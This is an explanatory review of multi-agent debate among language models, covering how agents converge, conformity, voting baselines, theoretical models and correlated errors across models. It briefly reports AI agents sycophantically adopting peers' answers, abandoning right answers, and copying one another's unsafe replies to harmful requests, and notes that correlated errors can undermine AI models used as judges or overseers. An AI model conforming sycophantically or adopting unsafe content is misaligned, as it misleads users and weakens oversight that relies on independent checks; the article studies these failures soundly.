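# Adding Different or Dissenting Agents to Break Convergence Between Language Models in Conversation

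## What convergence between agents is, and three ways to add a different voice

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers also run several instances together and let them talk to one another. Each instance has its own prompt and its own view of the conversation, and is called an agent. Researchers have used groups of agents for medical questions, financial calculations and programming tasks, expecting one agent to catch another's mistakes.

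Convergence means that agents' answers, stances or styles become more similar during a conversation, often until the agents agree. The definition doesn't require the answers to be correct, because a group can converge on a wrong answer as easily as a right one. A shared error is a wrong answer that several agents give, whether they started with it or talked one another into it.

A common remedy is to add an agent that differs from the rest. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from short debates on questions with known answers, where researchers can count mistakes. Researchers have measured long, open-ended conversations much less, and results from one setting may not hold in the other.

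### One debate, round by round

The standard procedure is multi-agent debate. Suppose five agents running on the same model have to work out what an £80 coat costs after a shop raises its price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The answer is £75, because the rise takes the price to £100 and the cut takes off £25.

In round one the agents answer separately. A and B answer £75. C, D and E answer £80 because they treated the two percentages as cancelling out. A vote at this point would choose £80 by three to two.

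In round two, each agent receives the other four agents' answers and reasoning, along with a request for an updated answer. C follows A's arithmetic and switches to £75. B, after reading three answers of £80, switches from £75 to £80. The count is still three to two for £80, although two agents have changed their answers.

In round three, the agents repeat the exchange with their new answers. B, D and E might redo the sum, so that all five finish on £75, or A and C might give up the right answer, so that all five finish on £80. A vote on the final answers then decides the group's answer, and it is unanimous in either case. Conformity means changing an answer towards the one given by peers, whether the change is for better or worse, so it covers both B's switch and C's.

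The procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They mostly ran three agents for two rounds on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67%, a majority vote among several agents 69%, and debate 82%. On a hundred grade-school word problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the gap between debate and voting was about the size of the stated error on either score. Later studies have contested the gains, mainly by comparing debate with voting on fairer terms.

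Small changes to the procedure can affect the results. One of the prompts that Du and colleagues tried asked for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents", while another offered those opinions only as additional advice. The second led to slower agreement and better final answers. Some designs also replace the final vote with a judge, or continue until the agents reach a consensus. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), consensus rules outperformed voting by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting outperformed consensus rules by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

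### Four outcomes behind the same agreement

The coat debate began with a wrong majority, which the group either corrected or kept. If three agents had started on the right answer, £75, the group could have kept that majority or corrupted it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) sorted debates into these four outcomes in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using six datasets and teams of three, five or seven agents.

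| Majority after round one | Final answer | Outcome | Share of debates, all six datasets | Share of debates, ethics dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong majority corrected | 20.73% | 3.25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong majority kept | 40.60% | 26.25% |
| Right | Right | Right majority kept | 35.04% | 58.25% |
| Right | Wrong | Right majority corrupted | 3.62% | 12.25% |

About one in three debates that began with a wrong majority ended right, and about one in eleven that began with a right majority ended wrong. The first rate depends heavily on one dataset of medical questions, where corrections made up 56% of all debates; they stayed below 25% on every other dataset. Agents on the medical dataset often produced reasoning without committing to an answer, so some of these "corrections" may be groups reaching their first real answer.

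Average accuracy doesn't show most of this movement. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debate methods, found that accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round because misleading consensus overturned valid arguments while debate fixed other errors. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that debate had a slight average advantage over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

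An observer can't reliably tell from the agents' agreement or stated confidence which outcome has occurred. Both endings of the coat debate are unanimous, and Du and colleagues had already seen debates settle on wrong answers that the agents confidently affirmed. Pitre and colleagues had agents report a confidence score each round. The score rose by about 10 points, to 89, in debates that ended on a wrong answer, and by about 6 points, to 93, in debates that ended on a right one.

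All four outcomes assume that the question has a known correct answer. Arithmetic problems do, but the question of whether a hospital should give a scarce organ to the younger of two patients may not, since people who have thought hard about it disagree. If five agents start out split three to two on that question and end up unanimous, nobody can classify the result as "corrected" or "corrupted" without first taking a side. The ethics column in the table avoids this problem only because the dataset gives each case a fixed label, so "corrupted" there means that the group moved away from the labelled answer. This scoring is reasonable for clear-cut cases but poor for contested ones.

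On a contested question, it makes more sense to ask what the group lost in reaching agreement. An agent may drop a minority position because another agent raised a relevant point, or because it was outnumbered. The group loses something in the second case even if the majority's view is defensible, and sometimes it is better for the conversation to end with the disagreement clearly stated and unresolved.

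Some tasks have a standard to meet but no single right answer. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on requests for harmful content, where the safe reply is usually a refusal. Copies of one model tended to adopt one another's unsafe replies, and debate produced harmful answers more often than a single agent answering once.

### Three kinds of added agent, and two times to enter

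Suppose a developer wants to fix the coat debate by adding a sixth agent, F. One option is to run F on a different model, which changes the group from a homogeneous team to a heterogeneous one. The developer hopes that a model with different training will make different mistakes.

An easier option is to keep the same model and change the prompt. The prompt can give an agent a persona, which is any character, profession, value or reasoning style. F, for example, might be given the persona of a meticulous accountant. Yang and colleagues count both options as heterogeneous debate, but a persona doesn't change the underlying model, so F would still get wrong whatever that model gets wrong about percentages.

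The last option is to assign dissent by instructing F to challenge the prevailing answer, whatever F would have answered itself. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design in which an "angel" agent argues for an answer and a "devil" agent argues against it before a judge. An assigned dissenter is certain to disagree, even when the group is right.

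Du and colleagues tried the first two options in passing. Giving the agents personas such as professor, doctor and mathematician raised accuracy on a hundred exam questions from 71.1% to 74.2%. ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, solved 17 of 20 word problems together, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11. Both samples are small, so these results are only suggestive.

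The simplest reason to expect a different agent to help is that more varied starting answers are more likely to include a correct one for the group to find (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*). Du and colleagues saw some groups finish right after every agent started wrong, but a correct starting answer clearly helps, and one can be enough. When Yang and colleagues had four copies of a small model debate competition mathematics problems, the group finished right on 64% of those that exactly one agent had solved at the start.

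F can be present from the start and give its first answer before reading anyone else's, or it can join later and read the conversation before answering. A latecomer may arrive after most of the changes in the agents' answers have happened. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran ten mixed teams for up to five rounds. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat. But a latecomer can respond to a mistake the group has already settled on, which is why Pitre and colleagues recommend a separate agent to challenge the current answer. They infer this from the failures they catalogued and did not test it.

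Whichever kind of agent F is, we need to know whether it changed the other agents' positions and whether they changed F's. The final vote isn't enough to tell. If F enters with £75 and nobody changes position, the count goes from three–two to three–three even though F persuaded no one. If F has switched to £80 by the last round, the outcome looks the same as if F had never joined. To measure influence in both directions, we need F's position before and after the exchange, and the other agents' positions with and without F. These comparisons still don't show whether the influence was good, since a dissenter can also talk a correct majority into a wrong answer.

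### The matched-budget vote

An extra agent can also improve a group just by supplying more answers to vote on. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 79%. Five agents debating for three rounds write fifteen answers. If they score 79%, their improvement over a single agent's 60% is no larger than a majority vote over fifteen separate attempts would give without any discussion.

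Voting can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies the model's most common answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time on that question, the majority of fifteen attempts is right only about 21% of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that when there are several wrong options and enough voters, the right answer is likely to win if it is the most probable single answer, even if its probability is below 50%.

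The matched-budget vote removes this effect from the comparison. The same models answer independently as many times as they would speak in the debate, and the majority answer wins. For a heterogeneous team, the models must also appear in the same proportions as in the debate. Otherwise, if F runs on a stronger model, a gain from F's better answers looks like a gain from discussion.

Most of the reported gains shrink against controls of this kind. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on four sets of questions. A single agent averaged 80.4%, while three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Choi and colleagues put the vote at a disadvantage by counting only the five answers the agents wrote before any debate. On seven benchmarks with one small model, the vote still averaged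 76.9%, against 73.8% for the best debate setting. Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods with one agent told to reason step by step, over 36 combinations of model and benchmark. No debate method clearly beat the single agent in more than a fifth of them.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of evidence for each possible answer. If the tally holds *n* counts in total and a share *p* of them favour the right answer, the agent gives that answer with probability *p*. It then reads *N* answers from identical agents and adds one count for each. On average, *Np* of those answers are right, so the expected new share is (*np* + *Np*)/(*n* + *N*), which equals *p*. The share can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

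The equation assumes that agents treat answers as mere counts. C did not when it checked A's arithmetic, and the equation fails for an agent that can recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this theory alongside a rival one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that debate can beat the initial vote under other assumptions. Some results hint at this on very hard problems, where independent answers vary too much for a majority to form. Yang and colleagues tested one small model on olympiad-qualifier mathematics, allowing each method sixteen answers, and got 11.1% from debate and 8.9% from voting. That difference is no larger than the standard error of the voting score.

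Debate and voting can produce the same number of answers but use different amounts of computation. Debating agents reread one another's work each round, so in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as voting. Debate would have done worse in a comparison that matched tokens instead of answers. They also found an error that lowered debate's scores. Some transcripts had grown too long for the space the software allowed, so agents returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before they reran the affected cases with more room, and by 0.06 points afterward.

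## Why copies of one model settle on the same mistake

In the coat debate, C, D and E each wrote £80 before reading anything from the others. All three run on the same model, so one habit from its training can lead each of them to the same wrong answer. A and B avoided it because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. In round two, B reads three answers of £80 and can't tell that they come from the same habit.

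Whether the discussion then helps depends on what an agent learns from a peer's answer. If it learns only that the peer chose £80, the discussion works like a running vote, but if it can also check the peer's reasoning, a single agent with the right answer could persuade the others. The main theories of debate differ on what agents learn from each other's answers.

### Repeated answers can outweigh the question

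Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that a model reading a text first infers an idea behind it, which they call a latent concept, and then writes from that idea. For the coat, one candidate concept is "the second percentage applies to the new price" and another is "equal percentages cancel". The agent gives each candidate a weight:

*weight* = *prior plausibility* × *fit with the question* × *fit with answer 1* × … × *fit with answer n*

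"Fit" is the probability that the model would produce that text if the text were based on the concept. The agent's next answer mixes what it would write under each concept, in proportion to each concept's weight.

To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose the question alone favours the right concept by 3 to 1, and each answer of £80 fits the wrong concept twice as well as the right one. The odds fall to 3 to 2 after the agent reads one such answer, 3 to 4 after two, and 3 to 32 after five, which leaves about a 9% chance that the agent works from the right concept. This can happen even if none of the five answers contains an argument. The multiplication would be reasonable if the answers were five separate pieces of evidence, but copies of one model repeat the same error for the same reason, and the formula doesn't account for that.

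Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, a single concept comes to determine the agent's next answer, and the other answers and even the question stop mattering. They also prove that in a group of identical models, the chance that another round changes the leading concept falls to zero as the group grows. These theorems describe very large groups, so they don't show how often a team of five gets stuck. They apply equally to a group that starts from the right concept, so such a group would be unlikely to abandon it.

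Estornell and Liu say a model has a misconception if, for more than half the questions that come from the right concept, it finds a wrong concept a better explanation. They prove that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. A sixth copy of the model in the coat debate would therefore be more likely to reinforce the wrong answer of £80 than to correct it. Estornell and Liu also doubt that other models would help much, unless they have been trained to avoid the error, because models learn from overlapping data. They give this as a reason for caution and did not test it.

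Researchers tested whether models follow a majority by showing a model eleven answers to a question. Some gave a target answer and the rest gave another. The more often the target appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. This can't be because the target was usually right, since the researchers had picked it at random.

In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, the gain from debate over a single answer shrank as the agents' opening answers became more alike on all but arithmetic. The measure of text similarity works badly for arithmetic because different calculations look similar as text.

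### Thinning out the repeats

If repetition causes the trouble, one remedy is to change what the agents read between rounds. Estornell and Liu propose three ways of doing so:

- Diversity pruning passes on only the answers that differ most from one another, so that five near-identical explanations of £80 might shrink to one or two.
- Quality pruning passes on the answers closest in meaning to the question.
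- Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in an answer, write a rebuttal and produce a corrected version for the group to read.

In practice, nobody can calculate which concepts a model has inferred, so the two pruning methods compare sentence embeddings instead. These are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Estornell and Liu ran six copies of a model for ten rounds and compared standard debate with debate that used all three changes. On high-school exam questions, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% with GPT-3.5 and from 70% to 75% with Llama-3, a small open-weight model. On arithmetic, Llama-3 rose from 33% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed with Mistral, another small model, going from 65% to 66% on the exam questions and from 19% to 18% on arithmetic.

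These comparisons don't include a vote with the same compute budget, and refuting misconceptions takes extra model calls for every answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra attempts at the question. Some of the changes also lowered accuracy when used alone.

An explanation of £80 and an explanation of £75 would both discuss coats and percentages, so closeness to the question won't reliably separate them. Diversity pruning favours unusual answers whether they are right or wrong. If four agents had written £75 and one had written £80, it would have amplified the mistaken £80. The proof that diversity pruning helps applies only to groups in which at least half the agents share the misconception, and a developer usually can't tell in advance which groups those are.

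Diversity pruning could matter a great deal for an outsider such as F. If only F writes £75, that is one of six answers under standard debate. With pruning, F's answer is likely to be kept because it is different, and the other agents may then read it alongside only one or two versions of £80.

### Why talking leaves the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result about copies by leaving out the content of the answers. Their agents only add up the answers they read, so a copy's expected belief stays the same, although the outcome of a single exchange can differ from that expectation.

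Give every copy a starting tally of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. A copy then gives the right answer with probability 2/5, or 0.40. It reads four peers with the same tallies, of whom 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 give the right answer on average. Its expected new belief is

(2 + 1.6) / (5 + 4) = 3.6 / 9 = 0.40,

which is where it started. Choi and colleagues also let each agent count its own last answer, so that all five copies read the same five answers and stay identical. The sum is then (2 + 2)/10, or 0.40 again.

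Any particular exchange can still move the agent a long way:

| Right answers among the four peers | Chance | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.67 |

In about 18% of exchanges, the agent switches from favouring the wrong answer to favouring the right one. Later exchanges have less effect, because four new counts matter less in a tally of nine than in one of five. Chance in the first exchange can therefore determine which answer the group leans towards for the rest of the debate.

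The result requires each agent's own belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, a symmetry condition that identical copies meet automatically. Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round, and found that it barely changed.

Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If they debate until they are unanimous and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the group is right only 60% of the time, because five identical votes carry no more information than one. On a question that each agent gets right 40% of the time, convergence helps, because the majority of five independent answers is right about 32% of the time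 and a unanimous group is right 40% of the time. So convergence lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and can raise it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Some of the experimental results don't fit this neutral picture. Choi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a hundred arithmetic problems. A single agent got 81% right and a vote among five got 99%, but five agents who debated for five rounds got only 67%. Loss of independence alone would leave a unanimous group at about 81%, so the lower score suggests that discussion led agents to abandon right answers. With another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent scored 73%, debate 85% and the vote 89%.

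Since neutral discussion doesn't favour the right answer, Choi and colleagues tried to make it do so. Under one rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the last majority. Under another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, the first rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%, and the second to 75.8%. A plain vote before any debate scored 76.9%, so both rules mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost in the debate. In the coat debate, where the majority starts out wrong, either rule would make agents less likely to abandon £80.

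Another experiment tested a rule that no real system could use, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy reached 82.9%. Some of the difference from ordinary debates must come from right answers that agents in those debates give and then abandon. Some may come from luck, because the rule also locks in correct guesses on multiple-choice questions.

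### Replacing one copy with an outsider

The same arithmetic applies when one agent differs from the rest. In an illustration with invented numbers, four copies keep their tallies of 2 and 3, and an outsider replaces the fifth. The outsider's tallies are 4.5 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.90.

Each copy now reads three copies and the outsider, so it expects (3 × 0.40) + 0.90 = 2.1 right answers. Its belief rises to (2 + 2.1)/9, or about 0.46. The outsider reads four copies and expects 1.6 right answers, so its belief falls to (4.5 + 1.6)/9, or about 0.68. Repeating the exchange gives these expected values:

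| | Each copy | Outsider | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After one exchange | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| After two | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| After three | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Adding the outsider raises the group's average belief in the right answer from 0.40 to 0.50. Discussion leaves that average unchanged, because the outsider's belief falls by as much as the four copies' beliefs rise in total. If the group votes before talking, the chance of a correct majority is 49%, compared with 32% for five copies. After three exchanges, the copies on average still lean towards the wrong answer, and the outsider has lost most of what made it useful. Under these assumptions, a developer should record the outsider's answer before it reads the others'.

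The average stays fixed because all five agents start with tallies of the same size. Suppose the outsider starts with 45 and 5 instead. Its belief is still 0.90 but is harder to shift. After one exchange it falls only to 0.86, while the copies rise to 0.46 as before, so the group average rises to 0.54. An outsider that is hard to move can therefore improve the group through discussion as well as through its vote, but it can do equal damage if it is wrong.

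Choi and colleagues extend their theory to agents that differ from one another. They define a measure of the group's "collective intelligence" and show that its expected value also stays constant through debate.

### When one right answer is enough

In the rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, debate beats the initial vote. As *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes their argument, they use essentially the same formula as Estornell and Liu but assume that the opening round contains a correct "seed", an answer that fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. The proof also needs some further conditions.

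A seed can outweigh a majority, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent starts undecided between the two concepts and reads three answers of £80, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. The odds are now 8 to 1 against the right concept. The agent then reads a fourth answer, which works through the steps from £80 to £100 to £75. If that text is twenty times as likely under the right concept, the odds become 20 to 8 in favour, or about a 71% chance. If the fourth answer had stated only "£75" and been only twice as likely under the right concept, that concept would have a 20% chance.

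The two theories differ in how much weight they give a correct answer. Choi and colleagues count every answer once, however good the reasoning behind it, while Hu and colleagues let a right answer count for more than a wrong one. Which theory is closer to the truth depends on the question and on the agent reading the answers. Most models can check the coat arithmetic, but two bare statements about the year of an obscure treaty look equally convincing to an agent that doesn't know the date.

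One of the theorem's steps shows that a group with a seed does better in the next round than it would have without one, but this doesn't mean the seed usually wins. A right answer may also fail to act as a seed if the agents reading it share a misconception strong enough to make its reasoning look wrong.

F can simply vote for £75 or show the working behind it. In the tally model, both have the same effect. If Hu and colleagues are closer to the truth, a single agent needs to show its working to have a chance of prevailing against three others.

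*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* draws on both theories for a method in which one agent leads, instead of all of them discussing as equals. The leader answers first. If it gives part of its answer a low probability, or is otherwise uncertain, it consults its peers one at a time and revises. Only the leader's answer counts, so a large group can't outvote it. The weakness is that the leader can be confident in a mistake. A leader that was confident in £80 would answer immediately, without consulting F.

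### A threshold for biased agreement

These theories treat convergence as a matter of degree. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adds that a group may converge quite suddenly. It draws on physicists' models of how large numbers of interacting parts align. Its own model predicts a critical level of conformity that depends on the agents' initial bias and the randomness in the debate. Above that level, the group is liable to get stuck in a shared and often biased position, even if each agent's bias is small.

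A textbook model of magnets shows how such a threshold can arise, though it is simpler than a debate. In this model, *m* is the lead of one answer over another, where 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity, and *c* is the strength of conformity relative to randomness. If every agent reacts to the current lead, the group can settle only where *m* = tanh(*cm*). The tanh function rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. At *c* = 0.8, the only solution is an even split, because randomness undoes any lead. At *c* = 1.2, the even split is unstable, and the group ends with about 83% on one answer, which a slight initial bias can decide.

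In controlled experiments, the change was more gradual than it would be in an infinitely large group, as expected from the physics. Similar behaviour appeared in more realistic tasks, including investment decisions and judging the output of other models. Mixing different agents smoothed the change and made biased consensus less likely.

Adding an outsider can help even when it can't persuade the others, because agents that differ in how readily they conform are less likely to adopt the same mistake together. This benefit is limited to biases that grow through interaction, so it doesn't extend to a group whose members all start with the same firm misconception.

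### Ten copies, with and without conversation

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested how conversation affects copies of one model. They ran ten agents on the same small model under three conditions. In the debate condition, agents revised their answers after reading short explanations from the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, agents read explanations that peers had written for different problems, which shows whether extra text in the prompt has an effect by itself. Each agent answered three times in every condition, so all three produced the same number of answers, and each condition ended in a vote.

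The researchers used three models and two tests. GSM-Hard has school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. "Agreement" in the table is the average share of the ten agents that gave the group's most common answer.

| Test | Model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated text | Accuracy: self-correction | Agreement: debate | Agreement: self-correction |
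|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

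Debate never beat self-correction. It was significantly worse than the better control in four of the six rows, and the differences in the two Llama rows could be due to chance. Debate also used far more tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used about 18,200 tokens per problem in debate and 5,400 in self-correction. Every row except Qwen on GSM-Hard uses only 100 questions, repeated three times. All three models are far weaker than current leading systems.

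Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three routes to failure. The first is conformity, which they attribute to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. They report that agents adopted the majority's previous answer up to 85.5% of the time. But that figure comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87% of agents already agreed before the debate began, so it appears to include agents that kept an answer they shared with the majority. In the unrelated-text condition, the rate was about 25%, as expected from chance on these four-option questions.

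The agreement columns are better evidence. Debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points for Qwen and Llama without raising accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, it barely changed Ministral's agreement, although the reported adoption rate was 80.5%.

The second route is fragility. Ministral agents that had the right answer on GSM-Hard gave it up 70% of the time after reading their peers. Agreement also fell, so the group wasn't converging on one mistake. Unrelated explanations did harm too, so part of the problem seems to be that this model has trouble with prompts that contain other agents' work. In 96 of the 100 attempts where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, at least one agent had been right at the start, and in 56 a majority had been. An outside agent with a good argument might not help such a group, because the argument would add more text to the prompt.

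Some apparent fragility comes from token limits that cut responses off. An earlier version of the MMLU-Hard experiment limited each response to 350 tokens. Ministral's explanations grew longer during debate, until 82% of them reached the limit before stating an answer, and accuracy fell to 40.7%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 62.0%.

The third route is what they call consensus collapse, in which some agent has the right answer but is outvoted. They measure it by the gap between how often at least one agent is right and how often the group is. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent ended with the right answer on 53.0% of problems and the group did on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

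However, the gap isn't a good measure of the harm debate does. On MMLU-Hard, it was larger in self-correction than in debate for all three models. Disagreement widens the gap because ten agents that disagree will often include one that is right, even if only by guessing among four options.

In all six rows of the table, at least one agent finished with the right answer less often after debate than after self-correction. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the share was 89.3% after self-correction and 69.3% after debate. For Qwen, it was 87.7% and 74.3%. The largest drop in the other four rows was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, from 67.0% to 53.0%. Debate removed minority answers from the group, including right ones. If F joined after the third round to look for a neglected answer, it would find one less often.

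Showing agents fewer peers didn't solve the problem. With Qwen, agents that read only two peers agreed less than agents that read nine, but were about as accurate. On MMLU-Hard, agents with two peers agreed no more than agents correcting themselves, but were still less accurate.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made the copies more varied but didn't help much either. At the higher setting, at least one agent was right in the first round on 80.3% of MMLU-Hard questions, up from 75.3%, but final debate accuracy rose by only one point, to 61.7%. This was the only case in which debate beat self-correction, which scored 60.0% at the same setting, and the difference could easily be chance.

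A preliminary run on GSM-Hard with Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, gave a similar result. Debate raised agreement from 79.3% to 96.5%, but its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for self-correction. A better version of the same model may make fewer mistakes, but these results give no reason to think its copies will argue over them for longer.

### What a changed answer means

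Agents can switch from a right answer to a wrong one without being swayed by their peers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that held the right answer dropped it 6.9% of the time in debate, 7.1% after reading unrelated text and 6.2% in the self-correction condition, where they saw no outside text. Nearly all of the losses in debate could have happened without a conversation, because asking a model to revise its work gives it another chance to get the work wrong.

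Agents may still be conforming when those rates look alike. An agent with the right answer is often in a group where most of the others are right too, which encourages it to keep its answer. The average combines these easy cases with harder ones in which a single right agent faces a wrong majority. Researchers have to control what the agent reads to isolate the harder cases.

Even in those cases, an agent may be responding to the answers in its prompt rather than to the fact that peers gave them. If so, hiding the agents' names would do little to stop copies from following a majority, because the answers would still be in the prompt. F's presence as a separate agent would also matter less than what F adds to the prompt.

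A developer could test this by running the same group three more times, once with F's message replaced by a plain request to reconsider, once with it replaced by an unrelated message of the same length, and once with F's message unattributed. If the copies change their answers just as much when the message is unattributed, the developer could insert the same text and it would work as well as adding F.

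## Whether different models make different mistakes

An added model can supply a missing right answer only if it is sometimes right where the others are wrong. To correct the coat debate, F has to work out £75 when C, D and E work out £80. Running F on another company's model makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

F can look different from the copies and still fail this condition. C wrote that the two percentages cancel. F might write that the shop has undone its own price rise, which is worded differently but still gives £80. F might also overlook the price cut and answer £100, which is a different answer but still wrong. F's errors differ in a useful way only if it gets some questions right that the copies get wrong.

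In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark for clinical genetics, models tended to give different wrong answers but missed largely the same questions. For 74.6% of the examples in one task, no model gave the right answer. Judging those models by how often they disagreed would therefore overestimate how much they could correct one another.

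### How many opinions a group is worth

Shared errors can be measured as the correlation between two agents' scores, where an agent scores 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each it gets right. If two models each miss 20 of 100 questions and their errors are independent, they should have about 4 misses in common, and the correlation is 0. If they have 12 in common, the correlation is 0.5, and if they have all 20 in common, it is 1.

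Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to turn the average correlation *r* among *n* agents into an effective number of independent opinions:

*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If each agent's score has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent scores has variance *v*/*m*, and the average of *n* scores with correlation *r* has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

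| Average correlation | Three agents | Five agents | Limit for any number of agents (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, two extra agents add only about a tenth of an independent opinion. Copies of one model can be even more redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ratings for the most correlated model and 1.8 for the least.

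The formula ignores differences in ability, so a weak agent with unusual errors looks as valuable as a strong one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed every possible trio from fifteen models. On harder questions, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

An average correlation also doesn't show whether errors cluster on certain questions. In this invented example, agents X, Y and Z each miss two of four questions:

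| Question | Wrong in one possible group | Wrong in another possible group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both groups, any two agents are wrong together on one question in four, as independence predicts. The correlation is therefore 0, and the formula gives a count of three opinions for each group. But a majority is right on only one question in the left-hand group and on three in the right-hand group. On every question, at least one agent in the left-hand group has the right answer, which discussion might bring out, whereas no agent in the right-hand group is right on question 1.

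Real models do fail together in this way. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and 17 of the problems were missed by every model. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 7 such problems. Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures, because with enough models one is likely to guess right. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options, 10 of the questions received no correct answer from any model.

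### Overlap between companies' models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared two models' agreement with what their accuracies would produce by chance:

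*overlap* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and give the same answer on 80%. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree by chance on about 65.3%. Their overlap is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

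More recent work tests models as judges. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' choices of the better of two replies with reference labels.

| Study | Models | Measure | Chance level | Overlap | Does it rise with capability? |
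|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 | Same wrong option when both are wrong | 33% | 60% | Yes |
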